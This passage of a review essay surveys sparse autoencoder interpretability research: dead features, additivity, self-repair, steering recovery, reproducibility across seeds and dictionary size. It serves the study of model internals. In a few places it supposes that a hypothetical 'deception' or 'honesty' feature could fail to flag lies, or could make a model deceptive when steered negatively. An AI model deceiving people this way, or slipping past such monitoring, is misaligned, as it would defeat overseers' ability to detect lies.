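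That would count against the realist view, but the experiment has two weaknesses. It ranked features by strength, which Templeton and colleagues found to be a poor way to identify the ones that matter. The edit also replaced the network's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and the table compares the result with the output without intervention. If that output came from the original activation, both columns include the damage from reconstruction error, which could explain why −29.64 and −29.63 are almost identical. Comparing the result with the output from the full reconstruction, with no features removed, would settle this.

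The same study contains clearer evidence that a network can hold information in a direction without relying on it. Rodrigues and Kang could tell from the network's internal states, with about 88 percent accuracy, whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule. But removing the directions that carried this information affected the network's performance about as much as removing random directions. The directions they removed did not come from an SAE.

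### Features that never fire

A dictionary can contain a feature that has the right direction but never fires when it should. Bal (2026) tested for this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a toy network that compressed 32 artificial quantities into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well, and their directions were known exactly, so Bal could find the feature closest to each one. Bal then presented each of these quantities on its own 500 times and checked whether its closest feature fired.

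In a poor SAE, 17 of the 22 closest features (77 percent) never fired, compared with 2 of 22 (9 percent) in a good one. The abstract describes these 17 as having passed a standard test of a close match, a cosine of at least 0.90, but only one had. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control over random variation, 18 features in the poor SAE passed the test, and 3 of them never fired. In the good SAE, the number that never fired was again 2 of 22. These later figures are a better guide to how often a close match is misleading, though they come from a single training run.

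The two failures in the good SAE occurred because the toy network had stored some quantities in pairs that pointed in opposite directions along the same line. Suppose quantity A adds (1, 0) to the activation and quantity B adds (−1, 0). An SAE can describe the whole line with one feature in the direction (1, 0). The feature has strength 1 when A is present, but when B is present the calculation gives −1, which ReLU sets to zero. The feature therefore never fires for B, even though its direction matches B's apart from the sign.

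Removing the feature when B is present therefore does nothing. But giving the feature a negative strength, which the SAE itself would never do, makes B appear in the output. In one such pair, this raised B about 310 times as much as it changed the other quantities on average. A feature can therefore be very effective at producing something it is useless for detecting. If a model stored honesty and deception in this way, a feature that fired only on honesty would give no warning of a lie, although giving it a negative strength could make the model deceptive.

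Otherwise, the good SAE did about as well as a realist could hope. The other 20 features fired when they should, and the median ablation changed its target about 134 times as much as it changed the other quantities. This shows that an SAE can find variables that a network uses, at least when there are few of them and they rarely occur together.

Results from a real language model were much weaker. Bal tested an SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, using example prompts to estimate each concept's direction because the true directions are unknown. Only seven concepts had a matching feature, even with the required cosine lowered to 0.5, and one of those seven features never fired. In the median case, ablating a feature changed the scores of words related to its concept only 1.6 times as much as the scores of words related to the other concepts. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts,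 including astronomy, cryptography and law. That feature might combine several unrelated concepts, or the prompts might have given poor estimates of the directions.

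## Whether features act independently

Removing features one at a time doesn't show how they combine. If two features are separate causes of a behaviour, removing both should have roughly the sum of their separate effects. If they work more like symptoms in a network, the effect of removing one should depend on whether the other is present. This comparison takes four runs of the model on the same text.

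Additivity is an imperfect test of whether features are separate causes. A match and oxygen are separate causes of a fire, but neither starts one alone, so their effects don't add up. And if the later layers' response to the activation were perfectly linear, the effects of any set of directions would add up, even random ones. Additivity therefore supports the realist view only if the effects of SAE features are more additive than those of other directions.

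### Measuring interaction

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how far features depart from additivity. For each prompt, they take the 16 strongest features at one token and remove different subsets of them. They leave the rest of the activation alone, including the reconstruction error. After each removal they let the model continue and record a number, such as its preference for the correct verb. They then find the additive formula that best predicts this number, which consists of a constant plus a fixed amount for each feature that remains. The additivity residual is the share of the variation that this formula misses:

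$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\text{mean squared error of the best additive formula}}{\text{variance of the behaviour across subsets}}$$

Here are three ways in which two features, A and B, might combine:

| Features kept | Separate | Reinforcing | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B only | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Variance | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 1 | 1 |
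| Additivity residual | 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

For the reinforcing features, the best additive formula is −1 plus 4 for each feature kept. It predicts −1, 3, 3 and 7, which is wrong by 1 every time, and the residual is 1/9. For the redundant features, the best formula is 1 plus 2 for each feature kept, which is also wrong by 1 every time. Ablating single features is misleading in the redundant case. When both features are present, removing either one changes nothing, so neither seems to matter, but removing both eliminates the behaviour.

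Adding a term for the pair would fit all three columns perfectly. Sixteen features form 120 pairs and 65,536 subsets, so Ma, Mei and Sala sampled 384 subsets for each prompt. They fitted their formulas to 256 of these and tested them on the other 128.

### Features against rotated directions

They did this in 18 settings, combining three language models with six behaviours such as copying a name, recalling a fact and choosing a pronoun. The median residual ranged from about 0.015 to 0.08, so adding up the separate effects usually explained more than nine-tenths of the variation. Features mostly interacted more in earlier layers. For factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the residual was 0.28 at layer 8 and 0.09 at layer 27.

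Ma, Mei and Sala tested whether the features themselves explain the low residuals by comparing them with rotated directions. They mixed the 16 features' contributions into 16 new ones that stay within the same subspace and add up to the same total. If the residuals were low only because the later layers are nearly linear, the new contributions should give equally low residuals.

The rotated directions did worse than the SAE features in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median residual was 0.022 for the SAE features and 0.120 for the rotated directions. More typically, the rotated residual was about twice the SAE's, and for number comparisons in the same model the two were almost equal (0.0646 for the SAE features and 0.0656 for the rotated directions).

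This favours realism about the basis, the particular set of directions that the SAE picks out. We would not expect a summary that divided the activation arbitrarily to outperform a random rotation so consistently. But a random rotation is a weak baseline because it blends all 16 features into every new direction. A dictionary with one feature for "blue square" might outperform it too, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

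Part of the gap may also come from how concentrated the effects are, rather than how independent they are. Suppose one of the 16 features matters far more than the others. The behaviour then depends mostly on whether that feature is present, and an additive formula can always describe the effect of one feature being on or off. Rotation spreads that feature over 16 directions, each of which can be on or off. If the behaviour responds nonlinearly to their sum, the directions will appear to interact.

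Features still interacted even with the SAE's own directions. Adding terms for pairs of features improved predictions in all 18 settings, raising the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of subsets from 0.978 to 0.996. The same number of randomly chosen three-way terms did less well, so the improvement didn't come merely from a more flexible formula.

Features interacted much more strongly in a steering experiment by Ma, Mei and Sala. They steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 combinations of 16 features that other researchers had selected for improving its answers to a multiple-choice exam. The additive formula left 64 percent of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and the pairwise formula still left 39 percent. The features came from 16 different layers, so each edit changed the activations that later edits acted on. Accuracy is also a harsher measure than a preference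 score, because an answer changes from wrong to right all at once. Even so, testing these features individually would have given a poor idea of their combined effect.

### Effects that add up but spread

Additive features can still be hard to control separately. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on artificial sentences with four known properties: active or passive voice, tense, sentiment, and subject area. Most features responded to only one property, but each property was spread over at least ten features. This is a good dictionary by the usual observational standards.

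Mueller and colleagues then steered the feature with the largest estimated effect on each property, setting it to five times its maximum. They used simple classifiers on the model's last layer to measure what changed. The intended property usually changed, but so did unrelated ones. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended property by the summed changes in the unrelated properties. It averaged about 0.3 in most conditions, so the unrelated changes added up to roughly three times the intended one.

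Yet when they steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, which explained between 93 and 100 percent of the variation. Suppose one feature raises the score for positive sentiment by 2 and the score for past tense by 0.5, and another raises them by 0.3 and 1.5. If steering both raises the scores by 2.3 and 2, the features don't interact, but each affects both properties.

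A low additivity residual therefore can't show that a feature stands for one thing. A "deception" feature could cover both secrecy and false statements and still combine additively with every other feature in the dictionary. The study used two fairly small models and very simple sentences, so it is better evidence that a feature can have one of these properties without the other than of how often this happens in ordinary text.

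### Does the model repair itself?

Interactions between layers also complicate ablation. In 2023, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". They found three attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that help the model write "Mary". When they removed these heads, other heads compensated for much of the loss. This is an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model offset the removal of an earlier part. The same year, McGrath and colleagues saw whole layers compensate in a larger model and called this the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed self-repair partly to the rescaling of activations and partly to neurons that work against an earlier head. They concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

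*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the GPT-2 case, removing the three main heads lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 from its normal 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Their method removes each candidate head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and ranks the candidates by how much their effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed the main heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57. The change in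 the backups therefore accounts for some of the repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no dormant component has to become active. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They gradually varied the signal in these core neurons using a dose λ. A core neuron has its normal value at λ = 1, its value for the opposite statement at λ = −1, and the midpoint between them at λ = 0.

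The dose scale shows how misleading an ordinary ablation can be. Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 4, and each unit of λ changes the value by 2. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives λ = −2, which reverses the signal at twice its normal strength. On the false statement, zero is further from the midpoint than the normal value of 2, so the same ablation gives λ = +2 and strengthens the original signal.

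At each dose, they measured how much a later direction contributed to the correct verdict. They did this by giving it the value it would have had on the partner statement, with the core neurons changed to match, and recording how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contribution approximately follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

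Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core signal, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to that signal. A direction with positive γ is a relay that passes the signal on, and one with negative γ is a counterweight. For example, a counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the normal model, 1 when the experimenter removes the signal, and 4 when the experimenter reverses it. The direction follows the same rule in all three cases, and only the signal it responds to has changed. Someone who compared only the first and last values would see the direction switch from hindering the correct answer to helping it.

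An emergency backup should stay level until the signal falls far enough, and then rise. To check for this, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line using three doses and tested it on two intermediate ones. The median error was within 9 percent of the direction's range of response. Of the 81 later directions that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

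The proportions depend on how the team chose the directions, all of which had weights linked to words about truth or falsity. The evidence also comes mainly from one task at one token. The units are neurons and directions calculated from the model's weights, not SAE features, so this work doesn't show whether a "deception" feature has counterweights of its own.

The two accounts of self-repair are more similar than they seem. Suppose an early part contributes 3 to the correct answer, and a later part contributes 2.4 minus 0.6 times the early part's contribution.

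| | Early part | Later part | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 3 | 0.6 | 3.6 | – |
| Early part removed | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Later part removed | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |

Removing both parts does twice the damage of removing each alone, added together, much like the GPT-2 heads. The later part looks almost dormant in the intact model, but it never switches on, because its response is linear throughout. The 1.9-fold damage therefore doesn't establish that the backups were dormant. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the main heads, which is consistent with a graded response. Ahmad and colleagues tested the GPT-2 circuit too, and seven of the ten heads they could reach responded linearly, all with negative slopes. "Opposition" may not describe all of these heads, though, because Gong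 and colleagues found that the backups already contributed slightly to the right answer in the intact model.

If later layers oppose an SAE feature in proportion to its strength, ablation understates the feature's direct contribution, but the effects of several features at the same layer still add up. If a backup switches on only after enough has been removed, the features will look redundant, as in the earlier table. The low residuals that Ma, Mei and Sala found fit proportional opposition better. However, most of their comparisons were about two-thirds of the way up the model or later, where fewer layers remain to compensate. A direct test would set a feature to several strengths and record how later features respond, as Ahmad and colleagues did with neurons.

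### Layers that undo each other

Layers can also partly cancel each other's output when nothing has been removed from the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the activation. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the two additions tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both additions have the same length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not show this pattern. The effect was absent early in training and developed as training continued.

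To test whether one layer responds to the other, the researchers rescaled the earlier layer's addition before the next layer received it. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and the response changed almost linearly with the scale. Removing it made some layers add in its direction instead, which looks like self-repair. But adjacent layers don't correct each other this way in GPT-2, where researchers found the backup heads, so this can't be the only mechanism behind self-repair.

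The correction is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how the next layer responds to small changes along the fifty directions that contributed most to the earlier layer's addition. Together, these directions accounted for at least 15 percent of the addition's variance. The next layer cancelled one group of them almost completely and strengthened a smaller group by about half. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that a layer adds several possible interpretations of a token and the next layer removes the ones that don't fit the context. For "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add both "thousand" and "million".

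If it is right, an SAE trained between the two layers would learn features for the rejected proposals as well as the surviving ones. A feature for a rejected proposal could represent something the model computed and still have almost no effect on the output. Patrawala and colleagues also suggest that steering may need extreme strengths because it has to overcome this correction. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by steering with features.

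### Feedback through generated text

Offsetting and corrective effects run only from earlier layers to later ones, so a feedback loop like the one that may keep a person depressed would have to pass through the text the model generates.

This might happen when a model switches language. Liu (2026) found in *Leverage Is Not Reach* that pushing a single neuron in the language model Qwen3-4B can switch the model's output from English to Chinese. If the push stopped partway through an answer, the Chinese text already written might keep the model writing in Chinese. That would resemble hysteresis in a symptom network.

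There is more direct evidence that repetition can sustain itself. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) studies models that work through problems at length and sometimes get stuck repeating a passage. As the repeated text fills the recent context, the model attends to it more, which makes another repetition more likely. Models may also slip into wrong answers more easily than they recover from them. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), changing a single step turned a correct answer into a wrong one in up to 87.5 percent of cases, but the best single-step correction worked in only 29.2 percent. The paper interprets this as a wide basin of attraction around the wrong answer, meaning that many different states lead to it. A simpler explanation may also contribute. A question usually has many wrong answers and only one right one, so a disturbance is more likely to do harm than good.

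Models can sometimes recover from steering while it is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain ordinary topics and steered an unrelated SAE feature on every token. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began an answer about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. It restarted and improved in this way in 3.8 percent of 4,877 answers, compared with less than 1 percent for four smaller models. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials.

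Reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, even if the model has not detected tampering with its activations. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by copying the beginnings of the off-topic answers into a fresh run with no steering. The model restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of these runs, compared with 2 to 3 percent under steering. About 95 percent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering, which suggests that steering mostly hindered the model's attempts to correct itself.

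Text explains less of what happens next. The steered model has to stay on topic while the feature keeps pushing it off. McKenzie and colleagues scored its relevance in three conditions, using 447 successful recoveries:

| Text under continued steering | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| No helpful text beforehand | 8.7 |
| After an on-topic passage of matching length | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

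The on-topic passage accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the correction itself, since "that was a mistake" may be a stronger cue than a relevant paragraph, or from some internal resistance to the steering. Selection may also have inflated the last score, because that condition included only cases that had recovered, whereas the other two used new continuations that might or might not recover.

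They also found 26 features whose activity differed between relevant and irrelevant answers. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, while removing random features of similar strength and frequency didn't reduce successful recoveries. So these features contribute to recovery as a group. But only about half were more active on off-topic text, and the rest were less active on it, so McKenzie and colleagues stopped calling them "off-topic detectors".

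## Whether another dictionary finds the same features

Most of the experiments so far took one dictionary as given. But a second SAE trained on the same language model may learn different features, even if it reconstructs the activations equally well. This is the basis of an argument against realism. A trained language model has fixed weights, so it has one set of internal variables. If two equally good dictionaries list different features, some of those features can't be the model's own variables.

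The argument also requires the dictionaries to be nearly complete. Two people who each list a hundred French towns may name mostly different towns, all of them real. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries left things out, including many London boroughs. A realist can therefore say that each SAE finds a different sample from a very long list. If so, each new SAE should repeat more of the features that earlier SAEs found.

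Two SAEs can agree without having found the right features. They could agree because they share a training loss that favours "blue square" over separate features for colour and shape. The same limit applies when psychologists test a questionnaire's reliability by giving it to the same people twice and correlating the scores. If the trait hasn't changed in between, a low correlation means that the questionnaire measures it badly, but a high correlation doesn't show that it measures the right trait. The comparison is loose because a trained SAE always gives the same feature strengths for the same activation. Retraining it is more like asking a second team to write a new questionnaire from the same interviews.

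Another reply is that two dictionaries can differ and both be accurate, as two maps can. One map might divide a country into river basins and another into counties, with hardly any region in common. This is a good defence of the dictionaries, but it doesn't support realism, because it gives no reason to think that the model uses the features in either one.

### Changing only the random seed

SAE training starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same text in the same order, so only the seed differed. An algorithm then paired the features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the directions the features add and once using the weights that determine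 when they fire. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

The dictionaries shared only 42 percent of their features. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Smaller dictionaries and longer training increased the overlap, and SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation strength overlapped more than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90 percent of features were shared.

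Many of the unshared features had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. The feature paired with it in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words.

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, which helps test the idea that each dictionary is a sample from a long list. If every feature had an independent 42 percent chance of appearing in each other dictionary, only about 1 percent ($0.58^8$) would appear in just one of the nine. The actual figure was about 35 percent. Those features could still be real if they come from an enormous list of rare variables, but they don't recur like the rest.

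In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a similar division using 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. Many features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing stable features did much more damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction than removing unstable ones, even though the team removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their firing less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the labels for unstable features and 11 percent for stable ones.

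A realist could reasonably give up the unstable features and defend the stable ones. But Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs lie in roughly the same subspace, which fits the comparison with maps. Suppose part of the activation is spread evenly around a circle. One SAE might cover it with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. They would rebuild the circle equally well, but the closest directions from the two SAEs would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so no feature would count as shared. In GPT-2 the common subspace was large, with about 60 percent as many effective dimensions as the activation, so we learn little about a feature from knowing that it lies there.

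### A few very large activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features that matter most to the model were less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole in most of the models they studied. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened next-word prediction. In five models, only 5 to 11 percent of the top 50 features recurred in another run, compared with 47 to 63 percent of the whole dictionary.

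The cause was massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few positions in the activation, often on the first token. Because of them, 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction. A TopK SAE limits how many features fire but doesn't penalise their strength, so it can rebuild that direction in many ways.

Suppose the large activation is (10, 0, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0, 0) could rebuild it at strength 10. So could two features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each at strength 8.33, because their second numbers cancel. Another training run might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), each of which has a cosine of only 0.36 with either feature in the first pair. Removing one feature of the first pair leaves (5, −6.67, 0) or (5, 6.67, 0), which halves the first number and adds a large error to the second. Much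 of the damage that makes the feature look very important therefore comes from breaking a cancellation that the SAE introduced. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature outside the dominant direction did 88 to 100 percent as much damage as removing the whole feature.

Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Penalising total strength also raised the share in GPT-2, from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. This makes sense because the penalty favours the single feature in the example, which has a total strength of 10, over the pair, which has a total of 16.7.

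However, the share of all features that recurred stayed between 44 and 68 percent. The features that rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1 percent of a dictionary. Massive activations therefore explain much of the disagreement about the most important features, but very little of the disagreement about the rest.

Features aligned with the dominant direction also make some ablation rankings misleading. Delisle and Tan chose five features from the top 50 and tried to use them to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the ordinary ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When they excluded the features aligned with the dominant direction, it worked in 9, 32 and 4 percent of cases respectively. These rates are still far below the roughly 64 percent in Gemma-2-2B, where the top features were already reproducible.

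### When two features are the same

These percentages depend on what counts as the same feature. A cosine of 0.7 allows two directions to be about 46 degrees apart, and some of the studies compared only directions, not when the features fire.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish similarity of direction, similarity of firing and similarity of effect. They prove that the first two can disagree completely. If one SAE has a feature for lies in novels and another has one for lies in emails, both could have the same direction but never fire together. If the later layers were linear, the three would be related as follows:

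$$\text{similarity of effect} = \text{similarity of firing} \times \cos(\text{output changes the two directions cause})$$

Two features that never fire together would then have no similarity of effect, whatever their directions.

Suvorikova and colleagues suggest treating a match between features as a matter of degree. Their method can divide one feature among several counterparts, and it gives more weight to features that fire often and strongly. In two SAEs trained on a tiny story-writing model, they compared two features that both fired on "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 99 percent of the first feature to the second, but that share made up only 55 percent of the second.

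For someone who wants to remove a feature, the most useful question is whether removing its match would have the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on models that process images. Let $\delta$ be the change in the model's output after removing a feature and $\delta'$ the change after removing its match from the other SAE. The error, summed over many images, is

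$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A match would just pass if removing it had the same kind of effect at half the size. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

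Direction alone is a poor guide because the error between what two features add to the activation also depends on their firing and overall strengths. If $c$ is the cosine between their directions, $\rho$ the similarity of their firing, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths, a similar formula gives the error as $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$. If the features fire identically ($\rho = r = 1$) but their directions have a cosine of 0.7, the error is 0.6, well above Li's limit. Applying the limit to this error gave a different result from the full test for at most 1.3 percent of pairs. The percentages may differ in language models, where Cho and colleagues found that ablating features for the same word could have very different effects in different dictionaries.

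### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues showed that partly random SAEs can score almost as well as normal ones on standard tests. The closest results came mainly from the mildest restriction, which still let each direction move some way from its random start. When they fixed the directions completely, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for targeted edits fell from about 0.73 to about 0.60. Fixing the rules for when features fire had similar effects, with 0.60 of variance explained and a targeted-edit score of 0.63.

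Those scores are still high for dictionaries with so much randomness, perhaps partly because the tests can draw on tens of thousands of features. In the editing test, for example, a program learns which feature strengths to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. A suitable combination may exist even among random directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) also found that several standard scores are noisy or fail to track how well an SAE recovers known features.

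Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs. Realists can also point out that random directions should fail a test of reproducibility. Two dictionaries with different random directions would share almost no features, whereas even the Llama 3 8B dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose trained shared 30 percent. Reproducibility can therefore help distinguish learned features from random directions when good labels and successful edits do not.

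### What happens in a larger dictionary

The differences are more systematic between dictionaries of different sizes. In feature splitting, several narrow features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature in a smaller one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into features for letters, for digits and for encoded text.

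In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one fires in its place. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for words starting with L that may stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. The training loss favours this for the same reason it favours a "blue square" feature. If the "lion" feature points along the sum of the "starts with L" and "lion" directions, it can rebuild the activation alone at a lower total strength. Ablating the "starts with L" feature would then have no effect on "lion".

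Some splitting is unavoidable when a concept needs more dimensions than the number of features allowed to fire for it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a sparse autoencoder must then use many directions to rebuild the concept accurately. For example, if a concept lies on a circle and only one of its features can fire at a time, four evenly spaced directions miss up to 50 percent of its squared length, while twelve miss at most 7 percent. A larger dictionary can therefore reduce its error by dividing the circle among more features.

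Other splits result from the training loss. The usual penalty is the same whether one feature fires at strength 4 on lies in both novels and emails, or two features with the same direction each fire at strength 4 on one kind. *C²R* (2026) proposes a penalty based on each feature's combined strength across a batch of texts. With one text of each kind, the penalty would be $\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} = 5.66$ for the single feature and 4 + 4 = 8 for the two features. This makes dictionaries more consistent, but it would also favour merging the features even if the model distinguished the two kinds of lie.

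Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features by inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information. Others made it worse by duplicating information the smaller dictionary already captured. Some of these resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features, which suggests that the larger dictionary had combined them.

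They then trained a second SAE on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary. It split an "Einstein" feature into parts labelled "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Leask and colleagues conclude that features can often be divided further, and that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task. The result is weaker evidence about the language model itself, which could have its own variable for Einstein whose direction overlaps with "scientist", perhaps because later layers treat Einstein and other scientists alike.

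### Are there atomic features?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that a model has $M$ atomic features and builds each activation exactly from at most $K$ of them. They also assume that the features occur in every combination and that their strengths vary freely. They prove that any other dictionary that describes the activations exactly must then contain the same features, if it meets one of these conditions:

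- it has $M$ features and uses at most $K$ at a time;
- it uses fewer than $K$ at a time;
- it has fewer than $M$ features and uses fewer than $2K$ at a time.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier example, in which a "blue square" feature replaced "blue" and "square", because the strengths in that example were fixed. If one activation contains 1 unit of "blue" and 3 of "square", and another contains 3 of "blue" and 1 of "square", a single "blue square" direction can't reconstruct both. Whether the theorem applies to a real model therefore depends partly on how freely the model's variables vary.

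The theory also predicts that an SAE too small to hold every atomic feature will find the most common ones, as long as it can use a suitable number of features at a time. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions.

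They also found that a broad feature can return after splitting. A feature for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. The drop in accuracy disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many features at once as the largest ones, so splitting may often result from allowing too few features at once.

These results are good evidence that some features don't depend on the size of the dictionary, although the experiments used a lenient cosine threshold of 0.7. The results don't show that a language model uses those features, because the experiments measured matches and recognition of known categories, not the effects of interventions.

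### Features that miss their own concept

Even a feature that appears in every dictionary may fail to fire when it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected passages on which a feature fired, had a language model write ten similar passages, and counted how many of those activated it. They used a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

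Differences between the new passages and the originals don't obviously explain the failures. Human judges rated 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of those that activated it. Sensitivity also fell on average as dictionaries grew, as one would expect if specific features absorb cases from general ones. A larger dictionary might therefore contain a more precise "deception" feature that misses more lies. The team could test only about a fifth of the features sampled from this dictionary, because many fired too rarely or stopped firing once the passages were shortened.

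The set of features that fire together can also be unstable. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, added adjectives to nouns and compared the features active on the noun. The changes in active features often didn't match what people would regard as a change in the concept. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, for example, so its "shovel" features should stay active. The language model may itself represent the noun differently after an adjective, so the SAE isn't necessarily at fault.

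In TopK SAEs, some of this instability comes from the cutoff. If a new feature enters the top K, another has to leave, even if its own score hardly changed. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that removing one feature changed which features fired at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Li also tried to transfer graphs of how features affect one another between SAEs with different seeds. Much of each graph disappeared, and the missing part involved features just below the second SAE's cutoff. Two dictionaries can therefore contain similar features but produce different graphs, because only one of them selects those features on a given text.

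Researchers who search a large dictionary also risk finding features that match a concept by chance. If 32,000 features had nothing to do with sentiment, a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would still select about 1,600 of them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls for this with "knockoffs", artificial copies that have the same correlations as the real features but no additional link to the labels. A feature passes if it predicts the labels better than its copy does by a large enough margin.

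Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features from an SAE for Pythia-70M for links to sentiment, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129 features, with an expected share of false discoveries of at most 10 percent if its statistical assumptions hold. It didn't detect a link between sentiment and the other 75 percent, which Enkhbayar describes as noise or spurious correlations. They may not be noise, though, because a feature for commas would probably also fail the test and could still be one of the model's own variables.

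## What the reconstruction leaves out

No dictionary discussed so far rebuilds a language model's activations exactly. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. The missing part may consist of features nobody has found yet, which realists can say a larger dictionary could capture. But if no sum of a few features can express it, the realist account of activations is at best incomplete.

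### Two ways to measure the error

Unexplained variance compares the size of the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary:

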